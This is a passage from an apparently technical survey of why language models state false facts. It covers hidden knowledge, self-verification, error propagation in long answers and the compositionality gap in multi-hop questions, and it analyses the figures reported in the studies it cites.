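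For those 400 people, each statement has a probability of 1 ÷ 365,000. This is just under the threshold of 1 ÷ 364,000, so the rule labels every date an error, including the true one. It is therefore wrong about 40% of the valid statements and none of the false ones, which makes err_iiv 20%. The 600 statements it labels valid have a total probability of 60% both in the model and in the training distribution, so δ is zero. This gives:

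err ≥ 2 × 0.20 − 1 ÷ 364 − 0 ≈ 0.397

The model's actual error rate is 0.4 × 364 ÷ 365, or about 0.399, so the bound is nearly exact here.

Now suppose the model instead picks one date for each of the 400 people and always gives it. It is still wrong about 40% of the time, but the rule now labels its guesses valid, δ rises to about 0.40 and the bound drops to roughly zero. The bound is informative only for a model that spreads its probability in line with what it has learned. Pretraining pushes models towards this, but later training can undo it. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, which is consistent with the bound because δ is again large.

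The factor of 2 requires many wrong alternatives. For questions with exactly one correct option out of *C*, Kalai and colleagues derive a similar bound in which the factor is 2 × (1 − 1 ÷ *C*). With 365 dates the factor is 1.99, and with two options it is 1.

The theorem doesn't predict what a model will do with a particular prompt. Its error rates are averages over a whole distribution, and a second version that includes prompts averages over those too. A model can satisfy the bound and still get any given birthday right every time. The inequality also doesn't imply that a verification question would correct a false statement, because Is-It-Valid is a rule that researchers apply to the model's generation probabilities without asking the model anything. In the example, the rule fails on the same 400 people whose birthdays the model gets wrong. Its error rate is half the generation error rate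 only because half of the test consists of random false dates, all of which it labels correctly.

### Facts a model holds but does not produce

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (*Inside-Out*, 2025) looked for facts of this kind in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and randomly sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each model. If the right answer was not among the 1,000, they added it.

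They then compared several ways of scoring the answers. One is the probability that the model generates the answer. Another is the probability that it replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. A third uses a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from the model's internal state whether an answer is right. For each question, they paired right answers with wrong ones and measured the model's knowledge as the share of pairs in which the right answer scored higher.

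One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B answered "BMW" with a probability of 76%. It never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. The candidates included two right answers and four wrong ones, so there were eight ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. Generation probability ranked the right answer higher in three of these pairs, the "True" score in five, and the probe in all eight.

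Across all questions, the probe measured on average 40% more knowledge than the best output-based score did. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama 3 8B. In 7.2% of questions, a model never produced a right answer in 1,000 attempts and gave the reference answer a probability below 1%, yet the probe ranked that answer above every wrong one. Gekhman and colleagues call this *hidden knowledge*.

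Ordinary users can't access the probe, and training it required questions with known answers. The "True" score is closer to ordinary use, and it outperformed generation probability for every model and every type of fact. So when a model judges an answer, it can use knowledge that doesn't appear in the answers it generates. But this judgment is unreliable. Gemma's probability of replying "True" was 98% for both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group".

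### How often a model rejects its own answer

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, and "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. In *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) measured how common such contradictions are. For factual questions, they had the model write one correct and one misleading answer, then asked it in a new prompt which of the two was right. The model is consistent if it picks the answer it had offered as correct. They used two answers because asking a model only whether its own answer is correct would reward one that always agrees.

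GPT-4 was consistent on 95.3% of factual questions and averaged 76% over five tasks. On an arithmetic task that required changing one number in an equation to reach a new total, it was consistent 62.0% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

A consistent model can give a wrong answer and then accept it when checking, so high consistency on factual questions makes a model worse at catching its own errors. In a 2024 test on the same collection of trivia questions, a later version of GPT-4 answered about 80% correctly. The 2023 version rejected fewer than 5% of its own answers. If it was about as accurate as the later version, roughly 20% of its answers were wrong, and at least three quarters of those would have passed its own check. This is only a rough estimate, because the two tests used different prompts and different versions of the model.

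*RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) applies a stricter standard, comparing how likely a model is to produce each of many candidate answers with how strongly it endorses them. A small model, Gemma 2 2B, endorsed the claim that a poodle is a mammal but was unlikely to continue "A poodle is a kind of" with "mammal". It also answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit, even though "fruit" was its most likely continuation for olives. The correlation between producing and endorsing an answer was 0.76 across a set of such category questions and 0.58 for synonyms.

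The poodle case is not necessarily a mistake. People more often call a poodle a dog, and a model that learns from their writing will too. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) builds on the point that a model may be more likely to give some answers than others even when it classifies them all as correct. The method corrects an answer's score by subtracting the probability that the model gives the same answer when asked for an incorrect one. Training with the corrected scores raised the correlation by up to 27 percentage points over the best earlier method, so the mismatch was still considerable in 2026.

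When a model writes a list, the probability it gives a name depends on how often people mention that name as well as on whether it belongs. A list of politicians from Boston can therefore leave out an obscure one who belongs and include a famous one from elsewhere.

### When judging is no better than generating

Several experiments found that models gain little or nothing from judging their own answers. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, had models write several answers to a question and then choose the best. They compared the chosen answer with a random one from the same set. In 54 of 56 tests, which also covered mathematics and following instructions, choosing brought no statistically significant improvement. These are some of the results on trivia questions:

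| Model | Random answer (% correct) | Chosen answer (% correct) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 37.1 | 20.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 53.2 | 56.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.1 | 69.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 79.9 | 80.1 |
| Flan-T5 XXL | 28.7 | 34.5 |

Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5 Turbo made the only two significant gains among the 56. A separate test covered two models, including Flan-T5, that learned by filling gaps in a text instead of predicting the next word. Both gained clearly on factual questions, which may mean that next-word training favours producing answers over judging them. But these models also differ from the others in their training data, so the comparison doesn't establish whether next-word training is the cause.

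Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, got a similar result with 3,610 factual questions. They collected 128 answers to each question from Qwen2 models and filtered them by the model's own estimate of whether each was correct. Accuracy rose by less than one percentage point at every model size. They argue that checking a fact requires the same knowledge as stating it, so a model that lacks the fact can do neither. They contrast this with Sudoku, where anyone can check a finished grid by a simple procedure without knowing how to solve the puzzle. Even there, only the largest models benefited from filtering. It raised Qwen2 72B's accuracy on small puzzles by 17 percentage points, from 8.8%, while the smaller Qwen2 models gained nothing.

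These results seem to conflict with hidden knowledge, but Gekhman and colleagues' figures largely reconcile the two. Their models answered 21.2% of questions correctly. Letting the probe choose among 1,000 of a model's answers raised this only to 23.7%, because the model often hadn't generated the right answer. When the researchers added the right answer to the candidates, the probe chose correctly 32.0% of the time.

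The wrong answers in such a set are also unusually hard to reject, because each was likely enough for the model to generate it. To test this, Jiang and colleagues replaced the wrong candidates with correct answers to unrelated questions, and models then did much better at choosing than at generating. The basketball figures come from a case between these two, in which researchers altered the right score and the model had no particular tendency to produce the altered one. *Mind the Gap* and *The Future of Facts* can therefore both be right about factual questions. How far judging outperforms generating depends on where the wrong answers come from, and on whether the fact appeared often enough in training for the model to recognise it but too rarely for the model to produce it.

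*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found that model size alone did not explain how much models benefited from checking their own answers. On one set of questions, checking clearly helped Qwen 7B tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones. On another set, the benefit varied between models and, for some, with the wording of the prompt.

An open verification question about a list item avoids the main limits of self-judgment. When asked "Where was Michael Bloomberg born?", the model produces a new answer, "Boston", rather than reconsidering whether Bloomberg belongs on a list of New Yorkers. The question goes from person to city, the reverse of the list request, so it uses an association that the model may not have used to write the list. A program or a reader can then compare Boston with New York. This works only when the check reverses the direction of the original request.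 If a biography gives the wrong year for Bloomberg's birth, both the original sentence and the verification question go from person to date, so any gain from asking again must come from something else about the long answer.

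## What happens to facts inside a long answer

Researchers have proposed four reasons why models make more mistakes in long answers. An early mistake may make later ones more likely (error propagation). A long text may make recall harder, whatever the text contains. A model may run out of facts it recalls reliably and move on to facts it recalls poorly. When a prompt contains several requests, they may compete with one another.

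Running out of familiar facts can lower the precision of a long answer, but it cannot explain why the model gets the same fact right in a short answer and wrong in a long one. The cause of an error matters for fact-checking because an obscure fact is still obscure in a verification question, whereas a mistake caused by the preceding text may disappear in a new prompt without that text.

### Biographies by GPT-4o

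*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, by Zhao, Liu and colleagues, tests three of these causes on one model. The researchers asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and varied only the requested length. A program split each biography into atomic facts and checked them against a Wikipedia page, then ran a Google search for any fact the page did not support. Precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 words and 90.5% at about 500. In descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, it fell only from 98.1% to 96.9%.

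The program's verdicts differed from those of human markers on 11% of facts, which is more than the whole decline. Its mistakes matter mainly if they are more common at some lengths than at others. Longer biographies probably contain more true statements about obscure episodes, which are harder to confirm online, so the checking method may account for part of the decline.

Precision also seems to drop early, after the first 100 words, and then stay almost level. If a 200-word biography has twice as many facts as a 100-word one, and its first half is as accurate as the shorter biography, then its second half has a precision of 2 × 92.2 − 94.5, or 89.9%. The same reasoning gives 89.4% for the last 300 words of a 500-word biography. This is a rough estimate, since a long biography is not a short one with more added at the end, but the sentence scores fit it. The first sentence, which usually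 gives the person's profession and date of birth, had a precision of 97.1%, and the rest of the biography had 90.8%.

To look for error propagation, Zhao and colleagues turned each biography into a series of numbers, with *xₜ* = 1 if fact *t* was unsupported and 0 if it was supported. They then calculated the autocorrelation, which measures whether errors tend to occur near each other. For neighbouring facts it is:

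r₁ = sum of (*xₜ* − *x̄*)(*xₜ₊₁* − *x̄*) ÷ sum of (*xₜ* − *x̄*)²

Here *x̄* is that biography's error rate. The result was about 0.1 for neighbouring facts and close to zero for facts further apart. Zhao and colleagues call this a weak, short-term effect.

When each fact is scored as right or wrong, an autocorrelation of 0.1 means that the error rate is roughly 10 percentage points higher after an error than after a correct fact. If 10% of facts are wrong overall, the error rate is about 19% after an error and 9% after a correct fact, so a fact is about twice as likely to be wrong if the previous one was. This raises the biography's overall error rate only slightly, because errors are rare. If every fact had the 9% error rate, precision would rise only from 90% to 91%. Some of the correlation may not be error propagation, because neighbouring atomic facts often come from the same sentence,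 and a sentence that confuses two events can produce several wrong facts from one mistake.

Next, the researchers falsified the first sentence of each biography and had GPT-4o continue from it. Harrison Ford's date of birth, for example, moved from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943. These are the precision scores:

| Opening | First sentence (%) | Second sentence (%) | All sentences after the first (%) |
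| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 97.1 | 92.0 | 90.8 |
| Falsified | 83.0 | 91.5 | 91.2 |

The false opening made almost no difference to what followed. However, Ford's films do not depend on his date of birth, so GPT-4o could continue truthfully without contradicting itself. The experiment did not test an opening error that later true statements would contradict.

Length alone had no visible effect either. GPT-4o wrote a section on a person's early life, followed by a 200-word section on their career, and the researchers scored only the second section. As the first section grew from 100 words to about 400, the precision of the second went from 92.5% to 92.3%. When the first section was about personal life instead, precision rose slightly. These texts are short for current models, so length could still have an effect in much longer answers.

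Finally, Zhao and colleagues compared 400 words on one topic with 400 words split between two. For each pair of topics, both conditions had the same total length and covered the two topics equally. Precision was higher with two topics for every pair, by 2.25 to 2.86 points. For example, it rose from 86.0% to 88.3% for early life and career, and from 82.5% to 85.4% for early life and personal life. They conclude that GPT-4o runs short of reliable facts when it writes at length on one topic, and that this is the main reason longer answers are less precise.

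The conclusion fits their results, though they did not measure how well GPT-4o had learned each fact. One of their examples fits less well. In a 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, GPT-4o dated his term as Chief Justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court from February 2010, but in the 200-word version it wrongly stated that he took the post in 2009. The model seems to have learned the date but failed to retrieve it in the longer biography.

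When a frontier model has used up its familiar facts, it may still have plenty of others stored, but it will recall them less reliably. Calderon and colleagues compared rare facts, from the least-visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages, with popular facts, from the most-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a difference of five points. Without reasoning, it could recall 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored and 84.6% of the popular ones, a difference of 21 points.

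### The order of the requests

The SLAQ test asks a model for the same five facts singly and together. Because the model doesn't choose which facts to give, exhaustion cannot explain the gap in accuracy between its short and long answers. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also found that accuracy in long answers fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth, a loss of about five points per position. They suggest that handling several requests at once places a growing load on the model.

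The same decline could occur if later questions are harder, since the model that wrote the five questions from each article may have started with the basics and moved on to details. Comparing short answers to the first and fifth questions would reveal this, but Obaid ul Islam and colleagues do not report short-answer accuracy by position. Omissions, which SLAQ counts as errors, may also contribute, since a model may be more likely to skip the last question than the first.

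The gap between short-answer and long-answer accuracy gives a rough check on how much of the decline comes from harder questions. If accuracy falls evenly from one position to the next, average long-answer accuracy is about 40.7%, which is 10.6 points below the first position. If the five questions were equally hard and the first fact did no better in the long answer than in the short one, short-answer accuracy would be at least 51.3% at every position, and the average gap would be at least 10.6 points. In UNCLE, the similar test on Wikidata facts, the average gap was 5.4 points. If SLAQ's gap is about that size, roughly half of the decline must come from harder questions.

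The evidence that requests compete is weak. In the GPT-4o experiment, asking for two topics raised precision, although the model chose which facts to include. In Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran's ListQA test, some model families were about as accurate on multi-faceted list questions as on single-faceted ones, while others did clearly worse on the multi-faceted questions, even though their answers were longer. The two sets of questions also differ in difficulty. A direct test would ask for the same facts one, two and five at a time, in shuffled order.

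Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also examined whether a model retrieves a fact differently in the two formats. For each of four small Qwen models, with about 1 billion to 4 billion parameters, they took 30 facts that the model got right in both formats and 30 that it got right in only one. They then switched off one component at a time by setting its output to zero. The components were attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process each token separately. They measured a component's importance by how much switching it off changed the score the model gave to the answer token. They then added components to a set in order of importance until the set reproduced at least 90% of the original score.

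This gave one set of components for the short answer and one for the long answer. Their overlap is:

overlap = components in both sets ÷ components in either set

The average overlap was 0.316 for facts that the model got right both times and 0.272 for facts it got right only once. If the two sets being compared are the same size, they share about 48% of their components in the first case and 43% in the second. The similarity between the two answers' rankings of attention heads by importance separated the groups better. A simple classifier that combined six such measures distinguished the groups with 76% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

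A model appears to use somewhat different components when it answers correctly in one format and incorrectly in the other, but this does not show that the difference causes the error. The two answers contain different words, which may involve different components anyway. Setting a component to zero also puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and can disturb parts unrelated to the fact. The study covers 240 pairs of answers, all from small models of one family.

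### Streaks of right and wrong answers

In SLAQ, correct facts in a long answer tended to follow correct ones, and errors tended to follow errors. Accuracy was 45% when the previous fact was right and 30% when it was wrong. It was 57% after four correct facts in a row and 24% after three errors in a row. Only the fifth fact can follow a run of four, and overall accuracy on that fact was 30.1%, so accuracy was nearly twice as high when the first four were all correct. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues describe this pattern as momentum, in which successes and errors reinforce themselves.

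Streaks can also arise when no answer has any effect on the next. Suppose a model gets 70% of facts right on half of the topics and 20% on the other half, and that the facts within a topic are independent. Its overall accuracy is 45%. Four correct answers make it very likely that the topic is an easy one, so the next answer is probably right as well:

- accuracy after four correct answers = (0.7⁵ + 0.2⁵) ÷ (0.7⁴ + 0.2⁴) ≈ 0.70
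- accuracy after three errors = (0.3³ × 0.7 + 0.8³ × 0.2) ÷ (0.3³ + 0.8³) ≈ 0.23

This invented example has streaks at least as strong as the real ones. SLAQ's choice of topics would also produce streaks, because half come from the most-viewed Wikipedia pages and half from the least-viewed. The real streaks are therefore poor evidence of error propagation. The autocorrelation that Zhao and colleagues calculated avoids this problem because it subtracts each biography's own error rate, so it compares each biography only with itself.

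Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, tried to control for topic difficulty in a different way. The study collected long answers from small open models, used Claude with web search to label each claim as supported or unsupported, and compared the error rate after each kind of claim. Over all answers from Qwen3 8B, an error was 2.85 times as likely after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. Restricting the comparison to answers that contained both kinds of claim reduced the ratio to 1.71. These are the results for the restricted set:

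| Model | Error rate after a supported claim (%) | Error rate after an unsupported claim (%) | Ratio | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 74 | 80 | 1.08 | 6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 48 | 68 | 1.40 | 20 |
| Qwen3 4B | 39 | 60 | 1.54 | 21 |
| Qwen3 8B | 29 | 50 | 1.71 | 21 |

The control is only partial because the restricted set includes both answers with one error in twenty claims and answers with nineteen, so easy and hard topics remain mixed. The 21-point difference for the 8B model is about twice the 0.1 autocorrelation for GPT-4o, and some of the excess may come from topic difficulty that the control did not remove.

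The ratio rises with model size mainly because errors after a supported claim become rarer. Chakrabarti concludes from this rise that errors snowball faster in bigger models, but the difference in percentage points hardly changes from 1.7 billion parameters upwards, and bigger models make fewer errors after either kind of claim. A related finding, that accuracy declines faster within the answers of bigger models, also depends on using ratios. On one set of prompts, Qwen3 32B's error rate rose by 153% over the course of an answer, from about 11% to 28%. Qwen3 0.6B's error rate rose by only 14%, but from 63% to about 72%.

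Chakrabarti also intervened while the models were generating text, using a larger model that computed its own probabilities at each token. Where the two models' probabilities differed greatly, the method made tokens with unusual differences less likely, while keeping the average difference the same. When applied only between an unsupported claim and the next claim, the method prevented 21% to 60% of the second errors. The words that follow an error evidently affect whether another error comes next. However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the first error, because the larger model's probabilities also reflect its better knowledge.

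A cleaner approach is to edit the earlier text and check whether a later fact becomes more or less accurate. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) compared edited openings with the original opening for the same model, prompt and position. Adding errors lowered later accuracy more than correcting errors raised it. This is better evidence that errors propagate than any count of streaks. It conflicts with the GPT-4o result, in which a false first sentence did no lasting harm. The results may differ because of how much of the text was false or how closely the false text was connected to what followed.

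### Errors that later statements have to support

Research on error propagation owes much to an early demonstration in Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions of three kinds, with 500 questions in each:

- whether a number is prime, where the answer was always yes
- whether a US senator had ever represented a certain state and attended a certain college, where the answer was always no
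- whether a series of flights connects two cities, given a list of flights, where the answer was always no

GPT-4 began its reply with "Yes" or "No" and then explained its answer 96% of the time, and ChatGPT did so 98% of the time. When asked whether 9677 is prime, GPT-4 answered no and explained that 13 × 745 = 9677, but the product is 9685. In a new conversation, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677. Overall, when asked separately about the false claims in their explanations, GPT-4 rejected 87% of them and ChatGPT rejected 67%.

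Zhang and colleagues explain that testing whether a number is prime takes a series of calculations, more than a model can do while producing a single token, so a model that answers in its first token will often be wrong. The answer then stays in the text, and because the model is trained to produce consistent continuations, what it writes next tends to support that answer. Since 9677 is prime, any factorization that supports "No" must be false, and a true explanation would contradict the first token.

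This helps explain why Zhao and colleagues found that errors propagated so little. A biography that starts with the wrong birth date can continue with a hundred true statements, but an explanation of why 9677 is not prime has to be wrong, because 9677 is prime. Errors should spread most when later statements have to justify an earlier one. In a biography, this could happen if the model confuses two people with the same name, or places a career in the wrong country and then has to name employers there.

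The percentages deserve some caution. Every number in the first set was prime, so the correct answer to every question about a factor was "No", and a model that tended to say no would appear to recognise its errors. The questions in each set also shared the same correct answer, so a general preference for "Yes" or "No" could strongly affect the models' accuracy, which averaged only 17% for GPT-4 and 40% for ChatGPT.

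Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question made both models reason before answering. They then got all of the senator questions right, and their error rates fell to 10% or less for primes and 30% or less for flights. When GPT-4 still reached a wrong answer, in about 95% of cases it had made a mistake that it could recognise when asked about it separately. Many current models reason before they answer by default, which avoids a premature "Yes" or "No" but doesn't prevent errors in the reasoning.

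Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated the effect of earlier errors from the effect of length. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to a set of five-letter words, then gave them one word per turn and asked them to keep a running total. The researchers replaced the record of earlier turns with an artificial one containing a chosen share of wrong totals. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even when that total was wrong, so an old error was not counted again.

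Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record of earlier answers contained no errors, so length alone did them little harm. Their accuracy fell as the researchers put more errors in the record, and larger size did not protect against this. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each reply kept their accuracy even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues noticed that the reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers, which may be why. The task supplied all the necessary facts, so it does not measure how errors affect recall.

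In *Contextual Drag (2026)*, models that saw failed attempts at a reasoning problem tended to write solutions that resembled them, even when the prompt labelled the attempts as incorrect. The effect was strongest in smaller open models and weaker in frontier models. If the same applies to facts, a model may check a draft's claims more accurately when it cannot see the draft.

### Earlier text that helps recall

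The text a model writes before its answer can also help it recall a fact. In Ma and Hewitt (2026), *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, the open model GPT-OSS-20B answered 45.2% of trivia questions correctly without reasoning and 60.1% with it. Olmo-3 7B improved from 41.4% to 55.1%, but a model with 1.5 billion parameters gained only one percentage point. Most of these questions do not require a chain of deductions, so reasoning seems to help the models recall facts they have stored.

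Training can increase the benefit. Ma and Hewitt rewarded GPT-OSS-20B for correct answers to trivia questions, and its accuracy on new questions from the same collection rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. In many of the newly correct cases, the model stated the right answer earlier, but its reasoning did not become noticeably better.

Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning helped most where recall was weakest, raising Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular ones. Models trained to reason also gave the right answer more consistently across repeated attempts, so the gain did not come from more varied guesses. Reasoning recovered only 5% to 20% of the facts that the models had not stored.

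In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why reasoning helps. They replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the words "Let me think", repeated to the same length. This filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on a set of questions written from templates. A single "Let me think" helped less. The extra tokens give the model more computation before it answers, even if they contain no information. On SimpleQA Verified, however, performance improved only up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined.

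The content of the reasoning helped as well. The researchers extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest as context with reasoning switched off. The model did better with these facts than with meaningless text of similar length. For example, with reasoning off, it named the wrong person as the tenth king of Nepal, but it correctly named Birendra when given a list of the other kings from its own reasoning.

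The earlier parts of a long answer can also help a model recall later facts. If a model has correctly named a king's predecessors, the next name may be easier to recall than it would be in a new prompt. This is another possible reason, besides easy topics, for the streaks of correct answers in SLAQ. It also means that asking a verification question on its own removes useful context along with any misleading context.

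Models' answers were less accurate when their reasoning contained false facts. On SimpleQA Verified, Gekhman and colleagues found that 41.4% of final answers were right when all the facts in the reasoning were correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On the template questions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions probably lead to both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. Attempts with false facts were still less accurate. Plotting their accuracy against that of attempts without false facts gave slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where 1 would mean no difference.

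This suggests that false facts do some harm beyond the difficulty of the question, but the slope is not conclusive. Each group could contain as few as ten attempts at a question, and random variation in such small groups would push the slope below 1 even if false facts had no effect.

When the researchers kept only attempts whose reasoning contained correct facts and no false ones, expected accuracy rose from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on the template questions. They identified the false facts by checking each fact separately with web search, which the model did not have when it answered.

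## Questions that chain several facts

In a chained question, each fact depends on the one before it, so an early mistake can make the final answer wrong. A biography, by contrast, can give a person's birthplace correctly even if it names the wrong spouse. Researchers call "What is the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse?" a two-hop question because answering it takes two facts, or hops. The first is that Ono's spouse was John Lennon, and the second is that Lennon was born in Liverpool. Lennon is the bridge entity, which links the two facts.

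A model can fail simply because it doesn't know one of the facts, and this becomes more likely as a chain gets longer. The compositionality gap leaves such cases out. Written as a conditional probability, it is:

gap = P(chain wrong | both facts right) = chains wrong with both facts right ÷ all chains with both facts right

Here is an invented example with 100 two-hop questions:

| | Chain right | Chain wrong |
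| --- | --- | --- |
| Both facts right when asked separately | 45 | 15 |
| At least one fact wrong | 5 | 35 |

The gap is 15 ÷ 60, or 25%. The model knows both facts in 15 of the 50 chains it gets wrong. In the other 35 it is missing at least one, so splitting the question would not be enough. It also gets five chains right without knowing both facts, perhaps by guessing or because it has memorised the answer to the whole question.

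Comparing two models' gaps can mislead because each gap covers only the facts that model answers correctly on their own. A larger model usually gets right some obscure facts that a smaller one misses, and these may be harder to combine. Its gap can therefore be at least as large as the smaller model's even if it does better on the chains whose facts both models get right.

### Self-ask prompting

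Press and colleagues documented the gap in GPT-3 models using two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026) cites this work as evidence that making models larger does not by itself solve the problem.

Press and colleagues also proposed a remedy, self-ask prompting. The prompt contains worked examples, each with a series of follow-up questions and intermediate answers that leads to the final answer. A model that imitates these examples would respond to the question about Ono's spouse by writing "Who is Yoko Ono's spouse?" and answering it, then writing "Where was John Lennon born?" and answering that. The model itself splits the question into simple ones. A program can also send the follow-up questions to a search engine. Chain-of-thought prompting, such as the instruction "Let's think step by step", has a similar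 effect but doesn't specify the form of the reasoning.

### How the gap varies

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* measured the gap in newer models, including two that write out reasoning before they answer, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1:

| Comparison | Gap at the start (%) | Gap at the end (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters | 72 | 39 |
| OLMo 2, from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters | 74 | 49 |
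| DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1 | 41 | 31 |
| GPT-4o to o4-mini | 49 | 18 |

Larger models had smaller gaps, but the improvement slowed as size increased, and Llama 3 did not improve between 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. The gap fell from 49% for GPT-4o, which answers at once, to 18% for o4-mini, which reasons first, although the two models differ in other ways too. That drop is almost as large as Llama 3's over its whole range of sizes.

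These percentages combine four tasks, and only two of them chain facts about the world: finding the birth year of a book's author, and finding the capital of the country where a park is. The other two were translating a word's opposite into Spanish, and adding 100 to a number and doubling the result. The prompts showed ten examples without explaining the task, so a model could fail by inferring the wrong task. A word can have several opposites, each with several Spanish translations, but the grading required an exact match, so some of the remaining errors may be acceptable answers.

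Longer chains are harder. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, sorted questions with two to four hops by whether a model knew all the separate facts. Their counts give these gaps:

| Model | Two hops (%) | Three hops (%) | Four hops (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J 6B | 56 | 73 | 81 |
| Llama 3 8B | 41 | 59 | 59 |

The gap grows more slowly than it would if every extra hop carried the same risk. Llama 3 combined the facts correctly in 59% of two-hop questions, which have one join. Four-hop questions have three joins, so the expected success rate is 0.59³, or about 21%, but the actual rate was 41%. For GPT-J, the expected rate was 8% and the actual rate was 19%. The longer questions involve different facts and may be easier in other respects, but models may also reach some answers without going through every hop.

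One such shortcut is a direct association between the two ends of the chain. If a model was trained on many texts that mention both Yoko Ono and Liverpool, it may answer "Liverpool" without identifying Lennon. On test questions designed to exclude such shortcuts, success depends heavily on the type of bridge entity. The best models succeed about 80% of the time when the bridge is a country but only 5% when it is a year. This may be because writers often refer to a country indirectly, as in "the capital of her home country", but seldom refer to a year that way.

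### From the bridge entity to the answer

A language model consists of a stack of layers. At each token the layers run in order, and each one updates a long list of numbers called the hidden state. On the usual account, a model that answers the question about Ono's spouse immediately goes through these steps:

1. The lower layers process the phrase "Yoko Ono's spouse", and the hidden state at the end of the phrase comes to represent John Lennon.
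2. Higher layers combine this with the request for a birthplace.
3. The layers above them retrieve Lennon's birthplace.
4. The top layer turns the result into probabilities for the next token, and "Liverpool" gets the highest.

A model runs its layers in order and can't return to an earlier one. If it identifies Lennon only in layer 20 but stores his birthplace in layer 10, it can no longer look the birthplace up. Biran and colleagues tested this idea by copying the hidden state from a higher layer into a lower one, so that the model could run through the layers again with the bridge entity already identified. Venuto and Venuto report that this corrected up to 66% of the models' wrong answers.

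But timing cannot be the only cause. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) point out in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* that if models stored facts in random layers, about half of all chains would have their facts in the right order. They also forced the right order in Llama 3 8B by training only its lower layers on the first fact in each chain and only its higher layers on the second. The model still could not combine the facts without written reasoning.

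Some correct answers do not seem to follow the four steps. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* used the logit lens, which converts a hidden state into the words the model would be most likely to output if it stopped at that layer. When Llama 3 3B translated a word's opposite into Spanish, the opposite was clearly visible in the middle layers, but when it gave the birth year of a film's director, the director's name did not appear. Tasks in which the bridge was visible were only slightly more likely to have high accuracy, so the direct route can work well.

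In longer chains, the answer can appear before the bridge. Liu and colleagues read hidden states by inserting them into a second prompt and reading the model's output. On four-hop questions, the final answer first became readable in Llama 3 at layer 4.2 on average, at the end of the question. The first bridge entity became readable at layer 5.6, at the name that starts the chain. They conclude that models recall many related facts at once and then select among them. They found no such reversal in two-hop questions, and in GPT-J's unfiltered averages the first bridge entity still came before the final answer. The model also may not use every fact that is readable in its hidden states. Still, broad recall would explain why accuracy on four-hop questions is higher than the multiplication predicts.

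### Facts learned apart and together

With real facts, it is hard to know whether a model has combined two facts or remembered the result. Balesni and colleagues avoided this by inventing 693 chains. In one, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. The researchers trained four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on 30 wordings of every fact. For 450 of the chains, the training text also included the two-hop question and its answer, so that the models could learn to combine facts. The researchers then tested the models on two-hop questions about the other 243 chains.

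The models learned the separate facts and did well on the two-hop questions when they reasoned in writing, but their accuracy was no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. The two open models assigned the correct answer no higher probability than the answer to another question chosen at random.

Llama 3 8B did better than chance when both facts of a chain appeared in the same training document. Reading about Russ and Showing together can teach a model to connect them directly, so the model could succeed without combining the two facts. The model also did better than chance with no extra training when the prompt contained both facts, mixed with facts from ten other chains.

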